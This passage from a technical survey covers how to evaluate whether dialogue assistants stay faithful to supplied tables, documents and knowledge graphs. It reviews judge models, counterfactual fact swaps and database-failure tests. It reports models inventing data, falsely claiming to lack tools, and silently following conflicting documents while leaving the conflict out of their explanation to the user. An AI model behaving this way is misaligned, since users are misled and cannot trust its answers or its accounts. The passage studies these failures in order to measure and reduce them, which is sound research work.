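
These corrected figures are estimates, and the second is still low. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and even in the corrected test they still had to guess what the user wanted, so the 41% doesn't measure how often a current assistant misstates a table. A better test would keep the user's words, drop conversations with no solution, and score only the assistant's lines.

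### Answers that have to be worked out

Some answers do not appear in any cell of the table. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, built a test called BOULDER from eight such travel problems. Two concern the price of a group's train tickets and of a hotel booking. Three involve finding the last train that arrives before sunset, the average time between trains, and the restaurants that stay open for a whole period. The other three concern the distance between two places, whether one is north or south of another, and the shortest walking route between several.

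The researchers generated 100 examples of each problem and gave each example to eight language models in two forms. In the first, the model received the question and the data in a single prompt. In the second, it played a travel assistant with search tools, and the same data appeared as search results earlier in the conversation.

Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the problems posed alone. All eight did worse in the conversation, and the difference was statistically significant even for large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the prompt gave the time of sunset as 7:57 pm. When asked directly, the model correctly chose the 5:59 pm train. In the conversation, it made up a sunset time of 9:20 pm and recommended a train that left at 7:59 pm and arrived at 9:27 pm, after both sunset times.

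Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature of the set-up at a time to find the cause:

- **Several turns.** Spreading the isolated problem over several turns lowered scores, and merging the conversation into one request raised them. This was the largest effect.
- **Tools.** Removing the search tools and their descriptions often raised scores, though not to the level of the isolated problems.
- **The assistant's role.** Adding the instructions for a travel assistant to the isolated problem lowered scores for about half the models.
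- **Fewer subjects.** Removing irrelevant subjects such as hotels from a question about trains helped some models and hurt others.

The models also wrote shorter replies in conversation, even when not told to be brief. They often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, sometimes with made-up data. In other replies, they claimed to lack the necessary tools, or inferred a direction from street names when the coordinates were available. In some, they applied a rule backwards, so that a customer with a 33% discount paid 33% of the price instead of 67%.

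The researchers did not test models that reason at length before they reply, because they considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant. Such models might close much of the gap.

BOULDER also shows how to score these answers. A program works out the right value from the records, and a language model finds the corresponding value in the reply. The researchers checked 5,760 of these extractions by hand and found that 95–99% were correct, depending on the problem. Prices and times must match exactly. Distances and intervals earn partial credit according to

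score = 1 / (1 + error / k)

where *k* is 500 metres for distances and 5 minutes for intervals, so an answer that is 500 metres out scores 0.5. An evaluator can do the same for any request that needs a calculation, and add the computed value to the expected set.

### Scoring whole sentences

A document has no rows for a program to count, so evaluators have developed scores that compare a whole reply with its source. Some use *entailment classifiers*, models trained to judge whether one text implies another. Honovich and colleagues' metric, *Q²*, instead generates questions from the reply and checks the answers against the source. From "Harbour Cafe is at 9 Mill Lane", it might generate "Where is Harbour Cafe?" and find the error because the source gives the address as 14 Dock Street.

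Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, tested such scores on BEGIN, a set of about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems. Three people labelled each reply as fully supported by its source, not fully supported, or too general to need support, such as "I don't know about that". About 23% were fully supported and 70% were not. The researchers found three problems:

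- **The scores reward copying.** On average, unsupported replies that reused the source's wording scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased it. This happened with every similarity score they tested, and with *Q²*.
- **Long sources confuse them.** The sources in *Wizard of Wikipedia* average 27 words. In the two other datasets they average 215 and 271 words, and there supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones.
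- **They undervalue admissions of ignorance.** Word-overlap and similarity scores rated general replies lower than unsupported ones, although "I don't know" is better than a false claim.

None of the entailment classifiers had an average F1 above 46% when sorting replies into the three groups. Classifiers trained on general entailment data did worse than ones trained on 8,000 examples made for this purpose, some of them by swapping entities or negating sentences. Models trained on general entailment data mostly learn to find contradictions, but many unsupported replies add claims that the source doesn't mention.

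Because these scores reward copying, they are least suited to catching wrong pairings. "Harbour Cafe is at 9 Mill Lane" copies a name and an address from the source but mismatches them, so it resembles the replies that these scores wrongly pass. *Q²* separated supported from unsupported paraphrases better than the other scores did, but it could not distinguish general replies from unsupported ones.

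Many of these scores also ignore the conversation. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks whether a social security account is free. "Yes, of course" is a faithful answer if the document describes the account as free, but it shares no key words with the document and makes little sense without the question. *Q²* also has trouble with replies that depend on the user's question. When a user asked about the genre of *Home Alone* and the system replied "it is a comedy", *Q²* generated the question "What is it called?" It then compared "a comedy" with "home alone" and rejected the correct reply.

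Nandwani and colleagues instead measure how much the document raises the probability of the reply:

score = log [ P(reply | document, conversation) / P(reply | conversation) ]

A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose it assigns "It's at 9 Mill Lane" a probability of 0.1 given the table and 0.0001 given only the conversation. The ratio is 1,000, and the score is its natural logarithm, 6.9. A reply that is equally likely with and without the document scores zero.

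The researchers chose a cut-off for each score on one part of BEGIN and tested it on the rest:

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 40% | 79% | 53 | 68% |
| FaithCritic, a classifier from the FaithDial project | 68% | 49% | 57 | 83% |
| *Q²* | 52% | 74% | 61 | 78% |
| Probability score without the conversation | 59% | 70% | 64 | 82% |
| Probability score | 61% | 82% | 70 | 83% |

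Here, recall is the share of faithful replies that a score accepts, and precision is the share of accepted replies that are faithful. The probability score has the best F1, and including the conversation improves it. But 39% of the replies it accepts are not fully supported, and rejecting every reply would be 77% accurate. The probability score's F1 was 58 on the dataset with the longest sources, compared with 77 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*.

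The probability score is particularly weak at catching wrong pairings. A table that contains 14 Dock Street makes that address more likely in a reply, even one about Mill Cafe, so "It's at 14 Dock Street" would probably get a positive score too. The score should be better at catching invented names like Bluebird Cafe, which the table does not make more likely.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators can also give the source and the reply to a large language model and ask it whether the reply is faithful. The usual way to test such a judge is to compare its labels with people's, often using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

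kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B split each reply into separate claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. The model labelled a claim "not enough information" if it found no evidence or if the claim was only an opinion. On 100 samples from each of two datasets, the model agreed with people 78% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.65 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other, close to the 0.71 and 0.61 between two human annotators. Santhanam and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much less in 2021, scoring only 0.15 on a similar scale when they judged whether replies were consistent with their source.

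Even with an accurate judge, the way its verdicts are combined can hide invented claims. Chen and colleagues' main score appears to leave out unverifiable claims, those without enough evidence to judge, since the percentages of correct and unverifiable claims often add up to more than 100. Their best system on *OpenDialKG* scored 87.7%, but 59.2% of its claims were unverifiable, so the judge confirmed only about 36% of the system's claims. Another version, built on Flan-T5-XXL, scored lower, at 77.8%, but only 20.4% of its claims were unverifiable, so the judge confirmed about 62%.

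Other recent results vary widely in how well model judges agree with people. In *SimXAI*, a model judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a reply matched a tool's output. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions from policy documents, GPT-5.4 rated replies from 0 to 2 for how well the documents supported them. It often gave the same reply a different rating than people did, so kappa was only 0.40, but the differences cancelled out in the averages, which were 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for people. On whether answers were correct, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 rated them more favorably than people did.

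The judge's prompt can also fit one set of examples too closely. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted its judge's instructions on 540 examples with the help of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then tested two judges on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. Evaluators should therefore set aside some human-labelled replies until they have finished writing the prompt.

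A judge's small error rate on single sentences also adds up over longer replies. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10–14% of summary sentences, and the worst on up to 29%. If a judge is wrong on 12% of sentences and its errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one sentence in 47% of five-sentence replies.

Some judges flag almost everything. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 210 task-oriented conversations. Asked directly, it had a recall of 97.3% and a precision of 36.9%. These percentages fit a test set with 75 faulty conversations, of which the judge found 73, but it also flagged 125 of the 135 good ones. GPT-4 flagged too few, finding only 23 of the 75 faulty conversations.

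Vukovic and colleagues then made the judge build a database from the source text, query it about the reply's claims, and reconsider its first verdict. On the 210 conversations, Gemini's precision rose to 58.9%, but its recall fell to 57.3%. Because the database came from the conversations, this mainly tested for contradictions within them.

The method did better on replies written from structured data, where precision rose from 76.6% to 86.8% and recall fell only from 95.5% to 90.0%. It can also catch false denials, such as a reply that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, when the database query returned a typical range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The method needs five model calls per reply instead of one and about five times as much input text.

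Asking for one overall verdict is riskier than asking separate questions. *SAGE* (2026) describes a fluent, relevant turn in which a booking assistant records an unsupported value and drops one that the user has just given. A judge that rates the whole transcript can accept this turn, but a program that compares the assistant's record before and after the turn catches both errors.

*ToolTurns* (2026) scores each criterion separately but then combines the scores into a total, with 20% for agreement with tool results and 30% for the correctness of the final answer. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because a conversation can contradict its tool results throughout and still score 0.8 out of 1 if the judge gives it full marks for everything else.

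A judge also needs the earlier turns to find contradictions. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), a GPT-4o judge received only the latest exchange, and its ratings of single turns correlated with human ratings at 0.42 to 0.63. But a longer transcript doesn't guarantee a good judgement. In the *SimXAI* tests, the judge agreed with people only 77% of the time on whether a question about heart-rate predictions depended on earlier context.

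### Which check to use

| Error | Check to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairing | compare pairs of name and value with the rows | the extractor may attach a value to the wrong name |
| Invention | list entities that match no row, then check the remaining claims with a model judge | opinions and small talk can look like inventions |
| Wrong count | count the matching rows with a program | the program needs the right conditions |
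| False denial | search the table for the item that the reply denies | the search may use the wrong name or conditions |
| Contradiction of an earlier turn | apply the constraint check to the whole conversation | it covers only values that the extractor finds |
| Wrong calculation | recalculate the value from the records | someone must write a program for each kind of question |

When the source is a table, the evaluator should start with programmatic checks. They take little compute, they give the same result every time, and anyone can trace an alarm to a row. A model judge can then check the claims that the programs don't cover, such as a remark that a cafe is quiet. When the source is a document, the judge has to check most of the claims, and the evaluator should have people label a sample of replies from each system, including replies that the judge passed. Reading only the flagged replies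 would reveal false alarms but not the errors that the judge missed.

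## Changing the supplied facts to see whether the reply follows

A reply can contain every expected entity without drawing on the supplied facts. Suppose a travel assistant has a table of Paris sights, and a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The assistant answers "1889", which matches the table, but a language model learns that date in training and would probably give it without the table. Entity recall is 100% either way. Whether the assistant uses the table matters when the table disagrees with what the model learned in training, for example when a museum changes its opening hours and the assistant keeps giving the old ones.

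An evaluator can test whether a reply depends on a supplied fact by changing only that fact and comparing the two replies.

### Swapping two addresses

In the cafe table, the simplest change is to swap the addresses of the two coffee shops:

| Name | Address before | Address after |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Cafe | 14 Dock Street | 9 Mill Lane |
| Mill Cafe | 9 Mill Lane | 14 Dock Street |

The driver again asks for a coffee shop with no traffic on the way and for its address. The expected set is now {Mill Cafe, 14 Dock Street}, so the faithful reply is "Mill Cafe, at 14 Dock Street", which was a distortion before the swap.

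If the assistant still gives 9 Mill Lane, it may have recalled the address from memory, read it from Harbour Cafe's row, copied it from an earlier turn, or assumed that Mill Cafe must be on Mill Lane. The swap cannot distinguish a memory error from a wrong-row error because the old address is still in the table.

Using a new value solves this problem. If the evaluator changes Mill Cafe's address to 27 Orchard Road and leaves Harbour Cafe unchanged, 9 Mill Lane no longer appears anywhere in the table. The evaluator must also change the address wherever it occurs in the conversation, or the assistant could take the old one from its own earlier reply.

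The evaluator should also run the unchanged version twice, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same input can differ. Only a change larger than this variation counts as an effect of the new address.

### Replacing names with labels

Sheikhi and colleagues suspected that language models rely on memory even when given the right fact. In one *OpenDialKG* conversation, a model replied as if Julia Roberts were married to Tom Hanks, which the supplied triples did not support.

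To weaken the influence of memory, QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, rewrote the conversations and the triples. It first gave each entity a label with its type and a number, such as Person1 for Robert Downey Jr., then replaced every mention with that label, including short forms such as "RDJ". A model given only "Person1" can't recall Downey's films from memory, so it has to rely on the triples.

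They then measured how well each reply agreed with the supplied fact, using their extractor, LLM-KAT:

| Model | F1 with real names | F1 with labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.0 | 76.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 83.9 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.8 | 89.2 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.9 | 88.9 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85.6 | 89.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.6 | 90.1 | +3.6 |
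| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 91.2 | +6.0 |

The score rose for all seven models, and QwQ closed about 40% of the gap to a perfect score. Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that the labels stopped the models from using what they remembered about the names.

The smallest gain, 0.3 points, may be noise, because scores varied by more than that when the researchers tested the DeepSeek models on a mixture of half real names and half labels. The mixture should score about midway between the other two versions, but the 7B and 14B models both scored almost a point below their midpoints. The 7B model's score of 75.3 was lower than with either version alone.

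Labels are also easier to match exactly than real names. LLM-KAT gives partial credit for word overlap, so a reply containing "Robert Downey" instead of "Robert Downey Jr." gets an F1 of 80%, while one containing the correct label, "Person1", gets 100%. Some of the gain may therefore come from models that used the right fact both times but shortened the real name.

QwQ, the model with the largest gain, had also written the labelled conversations, and the researchers did not check the quality of its rewriting. A more detailed prompt also helped. With real names, it raised the DeepSeek 7B model's score by 3.1 points, far more than the labels did. For the 32B model, the labels added 4.2 points and the prompt added 2.1, and using both brought its score to 90.7.

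A later experiment with invented names had the opposite result. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still had to add up to the total casualties.

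All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The drop was larger on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, where Claude lost 7.8 percentage points.

The two results are hard to reconcile completely. *MemoReason* asks for calculations and inferences, while the *OpenDialKG* test mostly requires a model to repeat one entity. But all nine models also did worse, by 2 to 9 points, on *MemoReason* questions whose answer is stated in the article when that answer was changed. Part of the explanation may be that an invented surname is harder to copy than a label like "Person1", and that the scoring favors such labels.

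Names also help a model understand a fact. *UniRel* (2025), a study of question answering over knowledge graphs, replaced entity and relation names with meaningless codes such as ENT1 and REL1. The Qwen models' answers became steadily worse as the share of codes increased. Unlike "ENT1", the placeholder "Person1" still indicates that the entity is a person.

A drop in accuracy when the supplied facts are changed does not prove that a model was reciting from memory. Familiar names made the questions easier, but the models rarely gave the old fact in place of the new one. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer about a fictitious article was the right answer about the original, and this was true of only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions.

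### Setting model memory against the supplied facts

Changing a value leaves in place the name that a label would hide, so the model can still recall what it has learned, but the supplied fact now contradicts it. The same conflict arises when a well-known museum changes its hours.

Early results differ on how often models follow a passage that conflicts with their memory. In a 2021 experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another entity, and models still answered from memory in 47% of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that supported a false answer, and the models followed the passage in 96% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

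*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise attributes the models' earlier tendency to keep the old answer to crude substitutions. A crude swap can leave details that still point to that answer. Suppose a document describes Mill Cafe as "in the old watermill on Mill Lane" and the evaluator changes only the address line. The document now contradicts itself, so "9 Mill Lane" may be a reasonable answer.

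The amount of evidence also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2022 study in which models given 50–100 passages instead of one repeated a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. The degree of conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory may matter too. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Heads that favoured the supplied text could switch to favouring memory when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

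Partial changes are harder for models than complete ones. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the entities in an article, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. An article about a real person with a few altered dates contradicts what a model learned in training, while an article about entirely unknown people does not. A real knowledge base is usually more like the article with altered dates, because most of its facts stay the same when one changes.

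Whether a model follows the supplied text also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments on facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted a model's resistance to the supplied text better than the fact's popularity did. A test set for a travel assistant should therefore include facts that change, such as opening hours and prices, as well as fixed ones, such as the dates of famous buildings.

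#### Which answer current models choose

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model, on documents that conflicted with what they had learned. GPT-5.4 and Claude answered from memory most often, while Gemini was closer to the open-weight models, which followed the documents more. All five were less likely to accept obviously false claims than plausible ones.

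The most common failure was what the study calls silent adoption, in which a model follows the conflicting document without mentioning the conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in the Gemini and Qwen models, the model points out the conflict but still follows the document. Gemini and the open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Claude flagged conflicts more often in the explanation than in its reasoning.

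The study treats silently adopting the documents' claims as a failure because the documents were misleading. A restaurant assistant should normally follow its table, so the same behaviour would count as faithful. The user may still benefit from knowing that the table is in doubt. If the assistant replies, "Our records give 14 Dock Street, though the cafe used to be on Mill Lane," the evaluator should count the new address as present and record the warning separately. The evaluator should score the reply rather than the model's reasoning, since either may include something the other omits.

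A model that follows its source more readily can do worse on some tasks. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the researchers added plausible text that contradicted the right answer.

#### When the conflict barely matters

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* found a much weaker effect when models only had to put supplied facts into words. The researchers took triples about Czech and Slovak history and culture and made counterfactual versions by swapping in other entities of the same type. Nine open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Scout, turned both versions into sentences, and Kimi K3 rated the sentences' faithfulness from 1 to 5. Sentences based on real facts averaged 4.49, and those based on counterfactual ones averaged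 4.44.

This could mean that the models followed the supplied facts regardless of what they had learned in training, or that they had learned little about Czech and Slovak history. When the researchers asked them to sort the triples into real, altered and fictional, accuracy ranged from 33%, which is chance, to 54%, so the models may have had no knowledge that conflicted with most of the facts. The researchers therefore also grouped the results by how each model classified the triples. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on triples they classified as real and 4.92 on those they classified as altered. Only the small models had a clear gap, averaging 3.88 and 3.44.

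In individual cases, the reply did follow the model's memory instead of the table. The researchers gave Llama 4 Scout the false date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, and it wrote 1620, the true date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not been born yet. An instruction to treat every triple as authoritative hardly changed the average score.

The judge affected the result more than the prompt did. The gap between real and altered facts was 0.18 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge and 0.05 with Kimi. When the researchers ran each judge twice on the same 540 sentences, 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores changed, as did 8.9% of Kimi's. Kimi also gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points on real facts and 0.16 on altered ones, a difference larger than the effect under study. Evaluators can avoid much of this by checking for the altered value with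 a program, which works for values like "1620" and "2013".

### Shuffling the relation between two entities

The experiments so far change entities. A triple also contains a relation, and a reply can name both entities correctly while misstating how they are connected. Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026), in *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG*, tested whether the relation affects the reply. They gave models the same prompt with three versions of a triple:

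| Version | Knowledge in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Intact | Iron Man, starred actor, Robert Downey Jr. |
| Shuffled | Iron Man, written by, Robert Downey Jr. |
| Removed | Iron Man, Robert Downey Jr. |

The test covered 3,216 turns from *OpenDialKG* and 778 turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia* supplemented with triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5, all from 2024.

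They measured how much a reply changed with

change = 1 − ROUGE-L(reply to the intact triple, reply to the altered triple)

ROUGE-L is a word-overlap score. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Identical replies have a change of 0, and replies with no words in common have a change of 1. Okonkwo and Arpinar then divided the change caused by shuffling by the change caused by removal:

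| Model | Ratio on *OpenDialKG* | Ratio on *Wizard of Wikipedia* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.932 |

They conclude that models mostly use the entities and ignore the relation, because a wrong relation disrupts the reply almost as much as no relation. They also say that larger models are worse because such models remember more about the entities. The two Llama models fit this pattern on both datasets, but on *Wizard of Wikipedia* the larger Qwen model has the lower ratio.

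#### What a ratio near 1 can mean

The ratio does not support the main conclusion. Consider two imaginary systems:

- The first system states whatever relation it receives. Given the shuffled triple, it writes that Robert Downey Jr. wrote *Iron Man*. Given only the two names, it chooses something else to say about them. Both replies differ a lot from the original, so the ratio is near 1.
- The second system ignores the relation and words its reply a little differently each time. Shuffling and removal both change the reply by the same random amount, so the ratio is also near 1.

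The first system uses the relation completely, and the second doesn't use it at all. Okonkwo and Arpinar describe a method in which replies to the intact and shuffled triples should diverge if a model uses the relation. But when they interpret the ratio, they treat a large divergence as a sign that the model ignored the relation.

Like BLEU, ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether the claim changed. If the original reply is "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man", replacing "starred in" with "wrote" makes it false but gives a change of only 0.23. Rewording it as "Iron Man starred Robert Downey Jr." keeps the meaning but gives a change of 0.54.

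Random variation would push the ratio towards 1 as well. Suppose that rerunning the intact prompt changes replies by 0.40, shuffling changes them by 0.50 and removal by 0.55. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91. Subtracting 0.40 from both gives 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67. The researchers' conference presentation includes no rerun of the intact prompt. The variation may have been small in some cases, since one reply they print is word for word the same after shuffling. But the version without a relation also lays out the prompt differently, and that alone could change the wording.

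The human ratings are better evidence, and they suggest instead that the relation does affect the reply. Three people compared GPT-4o's replies to intact and shuffled triples on 100 *OpenDialKG* turns without knowing which was which. They preferred the reply to the intact triple in 53% of cases and the reply to the shuffled one in 8%. If the relation had no effect, the two figures should be about equal.

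The raters could not tell which reply came from the corrupted triple in 58% of cases, which suggests that the relation often made little visible difference. They also missed the corruption in 95% of the turns where the change score was zero, but this adds no evidence because the two replies in those turns were identical.

The printed examples include one reply that ignored the altered fact and one that followed it. In the first, a triple gave young-adult fiction as the genre of the novel *Blood Promise*, and the shuffled version listed young-adult fiction as an actor in it. GPT-4o's reply did not change, which is arguably sensible because a genre cannot act. In the second, the shuffled triple linked the film *The Apostle* to Robert Duvall by "sport played", which led the model to make an irrelevant remark about the baseball roles Duvall had played.

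A clearer test would replace a relation with another that makes sense for the same two entities, such as "directed by" for "written by", and check which relation the reply states. The reply follows the altered triple if it says "Duvall directed it" rather than "Duvall wrote it". The evaluator should also choose entities for which the model has not already learned both facts in training. Duvall both wrote and directed *The Apostle*, so a reply that mentions both roles may come from the model's training.

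### Making the database fail

Removing the facts altogether tests whether a system fills the gap from memory or invention. *When the Database Fails* took the user's first message from 400 conversations in MultiWOZ and paired each with a database response. One hundred responses were normal. The others came in equal numbers from three kinds of failure, each with its own correct reply:

- The database finds no matching record. The assistant should report this and offer to relax the user's conditions.
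- The database returns records from the wrong domain, such as trains for a hotel request. The assistant should notice the mismatch and check with the user.
- The database returns a timeout or a server error. The assistant should apologise and ask the user to try again.

The researchers repeated the test on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), which covers 20 domains including flights, events and media. They ran six models with 7–9 billion parameters, versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, with three prompts each. The plain prompt contained the database response without instructions. The second told the model not to make things up and to admit failures. The recovery prompt gave a separate procedure for each kind of failure. For records from the wrong domain, it told the model to "state the result appears to be from the wrong domain" and ask the user to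 confirm. It also prohibited inventing venue names, booking references and confirmation details.

The table gives the share of MultiWOZ replies that contained a result the database had not returned, averaged over the six models:

| Database response | Plain prompt | Honesty instruction | Recovery prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching record | 34.3% | 28% | 26.3% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 30% | 20.8% |
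| Error | 39.7% | 25% | 14.2% |
| Published average | 30.5% | 20.6% | 15.3% |

The recovery prompt halved the average without any retraining. On SGD, the average fell from 20.9% to 12.2%.

The published averages are lower than most of the figures above them, apparently because they include the normal responses. Normal responses made up a quarter of the test, and no reply to one contained an invented result. Over the failed lookups alone, the averages are about 41% with the plain prompt and 20% with the recovery prompt. The recovery prompt cuts the rate by about half, but the published averages understate how often a user whose lookup fails gets an invented result.

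With the plain prompt, records from the wrong domain caused the most errors. The researchers call this the hardest failure and suggest that models often pick up vocabulary from the wrong records instead of detecting the mismatch. But with the recovery prompt, empty results caused more errors than wrong-domain records (26.3% versus 20.8% on MultiWOZ, and 18.0% versus 17.0% on SGD). This may be because the prompt asks the model to offer alternatives after an empty result, and the model then names one.

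The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 37.8% to 5.8%, but Phi-3's fell only from 44.5% to 35.2%. The simpler honesty instruction lowered Phi-3's average further, to 31.0%. On SGD, Phi-3 did worse with the recovery prompt (37.0%) than with the plain prompt (32.2%). Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

A program identified the invented results by searching for patterns in the text, which can miss errors. On a narrower measure that counts only explicit false promises, such as a made-up booking confirmation, the program rated at least 98.8% of every model's replies safe. But when nine people read 60 replies to failed lookups, a majority judged that six contained a false commitment. Four of these came from the plain prompt, two from the honesty instruction and none from the recovery prompt. With only about 20 replies per prompt,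 a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

The test also stopped each conversation after one reply, so it did not cover what happens when the user tries again. The models were small, and an assistant built on a larger model may do better. Repeating the test on one would be easy because it needs only altered database responses.

### Running the tests on one system

An evaluator can run these experiments in sequence on the same conversations. Suppose a test set has 200 turns, each from a different conversation and each requiring one address.

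1. **Run the system normally.** Score the replies as usual.
2. **Run it with perfect lookup.** Replace the database response with the one that a faultless query would return.
3. **Repeat the second run.** The difference between two identical runs measures ordinary variation.
4. **Change the facts.** Keep perfect lookup, but give each expected address a new value.
5. **Break the lookup.** Return no record, records from another domain, and an error, each on the same turns.

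#### Lookup errors and writing errors

In the normal run, an address may be missing because the system searched for the wrong cafe, or because it had the right row and left the address out. The second run uses perfect lookup, which removes the first cause. If the system gives the right address in 130 of the 200 normal replies and 170 of the replies with perfect lookup, better searching could fix about 40 errors. The other 30 arise when the system reads the row or writes the reply.

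Sheikhi and colleagues' experiment is a test of this kind because every model received the right triple for every turn. So a faulty search cannot explain why QwQ fell almost 9 points short of a perfect score even with labels.

The perfect response should contain as many rows as a correct query would normally return. If the query usually returns ten cafes and the evaluator supplies only Mill Cafe, the system no longer has to choose among the rows, which would make the lookup look worse than it is and the writing look better. The evaluator can run both versions to measure how much this choice affects the results.

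The same method applies to an assistant that keeps notes about its user. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting information about a person. Besides an "oracle" track, it had a "pipeline" track in which a program first extracted the notes, which could preserve all, part or none of the conflict. A model cannot point out a disagreement if the notes omit one version of the fact, so a failure in this track may come from the notes. The models generally recognised a conflict more reliably than they acted on it, for example by asking the user to clarify.

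#### Scoring the changed facts

The new addresses should be plausible, of the same category as the old ones, and absent from the rest of the table and the conversation. Related values need to change together. If the evaluator alters a departure time, the arrival time and journey length must still agree with it, as in the rules for *MemoReason*. If the source is a document, the evaluator needs to rewrite every passage that mentions the old address.

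Each reply to the changed facts falls into one of four groups:

| Reply contains | Replies | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| the new address | 150 | the reply follows the table |
| the old address | 12 | the address came from memory |
| another address | 8 | a wrong row or an invention |
| no address | 30 | an omission |

If a reply gives both addresses, the evaluator should read it, since it may be a sensible warning about a conflict.

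With perfect lookup, the system was right in 170 of the replies to the original facts (85%) and 150 of the replies to the changed ones (75%). The 12 replies with the old address account for more than half of the drop. The original score therefore included some correct addresses that did not depend on the table, and the 75% is a better guide to how the system will handle a changed address.

The 20-reply drop has to be larger than ordinary variation. Because the two runs use the same turns, the evaluator can ignore those where both replies were right or both were wrong. Suppose 26 turns went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. If the change had no effect, each of these 32 turns would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests. This is McNemar's exact test, which *When the Database Fails* used to compare prompts. It assumes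 that the turns are independent, so the example has one turn per conversation. The evaluator can also apply the test to the two identical runs, which should show no clear difference.

If a company's table contains only private facts, few replies will contain an old value because the model was not trained on the table. The test is still useful if the developers trained the system on conversations about that table. The evaluator should report results by category, since a model may know a museum's opening year but not its phone number.

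#### Scoring the failed lookups

The broken runs have no expected entities to recall, so the evaluator instead measures the share of replies that contain a name or value found in neither the conversation nor the database response. It also measures the share that take the right action, such as saying that nothing matches. Both shares should cover only failed lookups and be reported separately for each kind of failure.

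Wrong-domain records need an extra check. If the user asks for a hotel and the database returns trains, a reply that offers a train repeats a supplied entity and invents nothing, but it is useless to the user. Only the second count would detect this error.

A recovery prompt may also make the system too cautious, so that it replies "I couldn't find that" even when the database returned an address. To check for this, the evaluator should rerun the normal lookups with the new prompt and calculate entity recall again.

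## Repairing omissions, distortions and inventions

When a system has the right row and still gives the driver the wrong address, its developers can change how it generates replies, check each draft before the driver hears it, or train it on better examples. Each repair fixes only some errors, and several make replies worse in ways that entity recall does not measure.

### Copying values from the table

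A language model normally builds an address word by word from its whole vocabulary, so it can produce a wrong one such as "8 Mill Lane". A copying mechanism lets the model take the address from the table instead.

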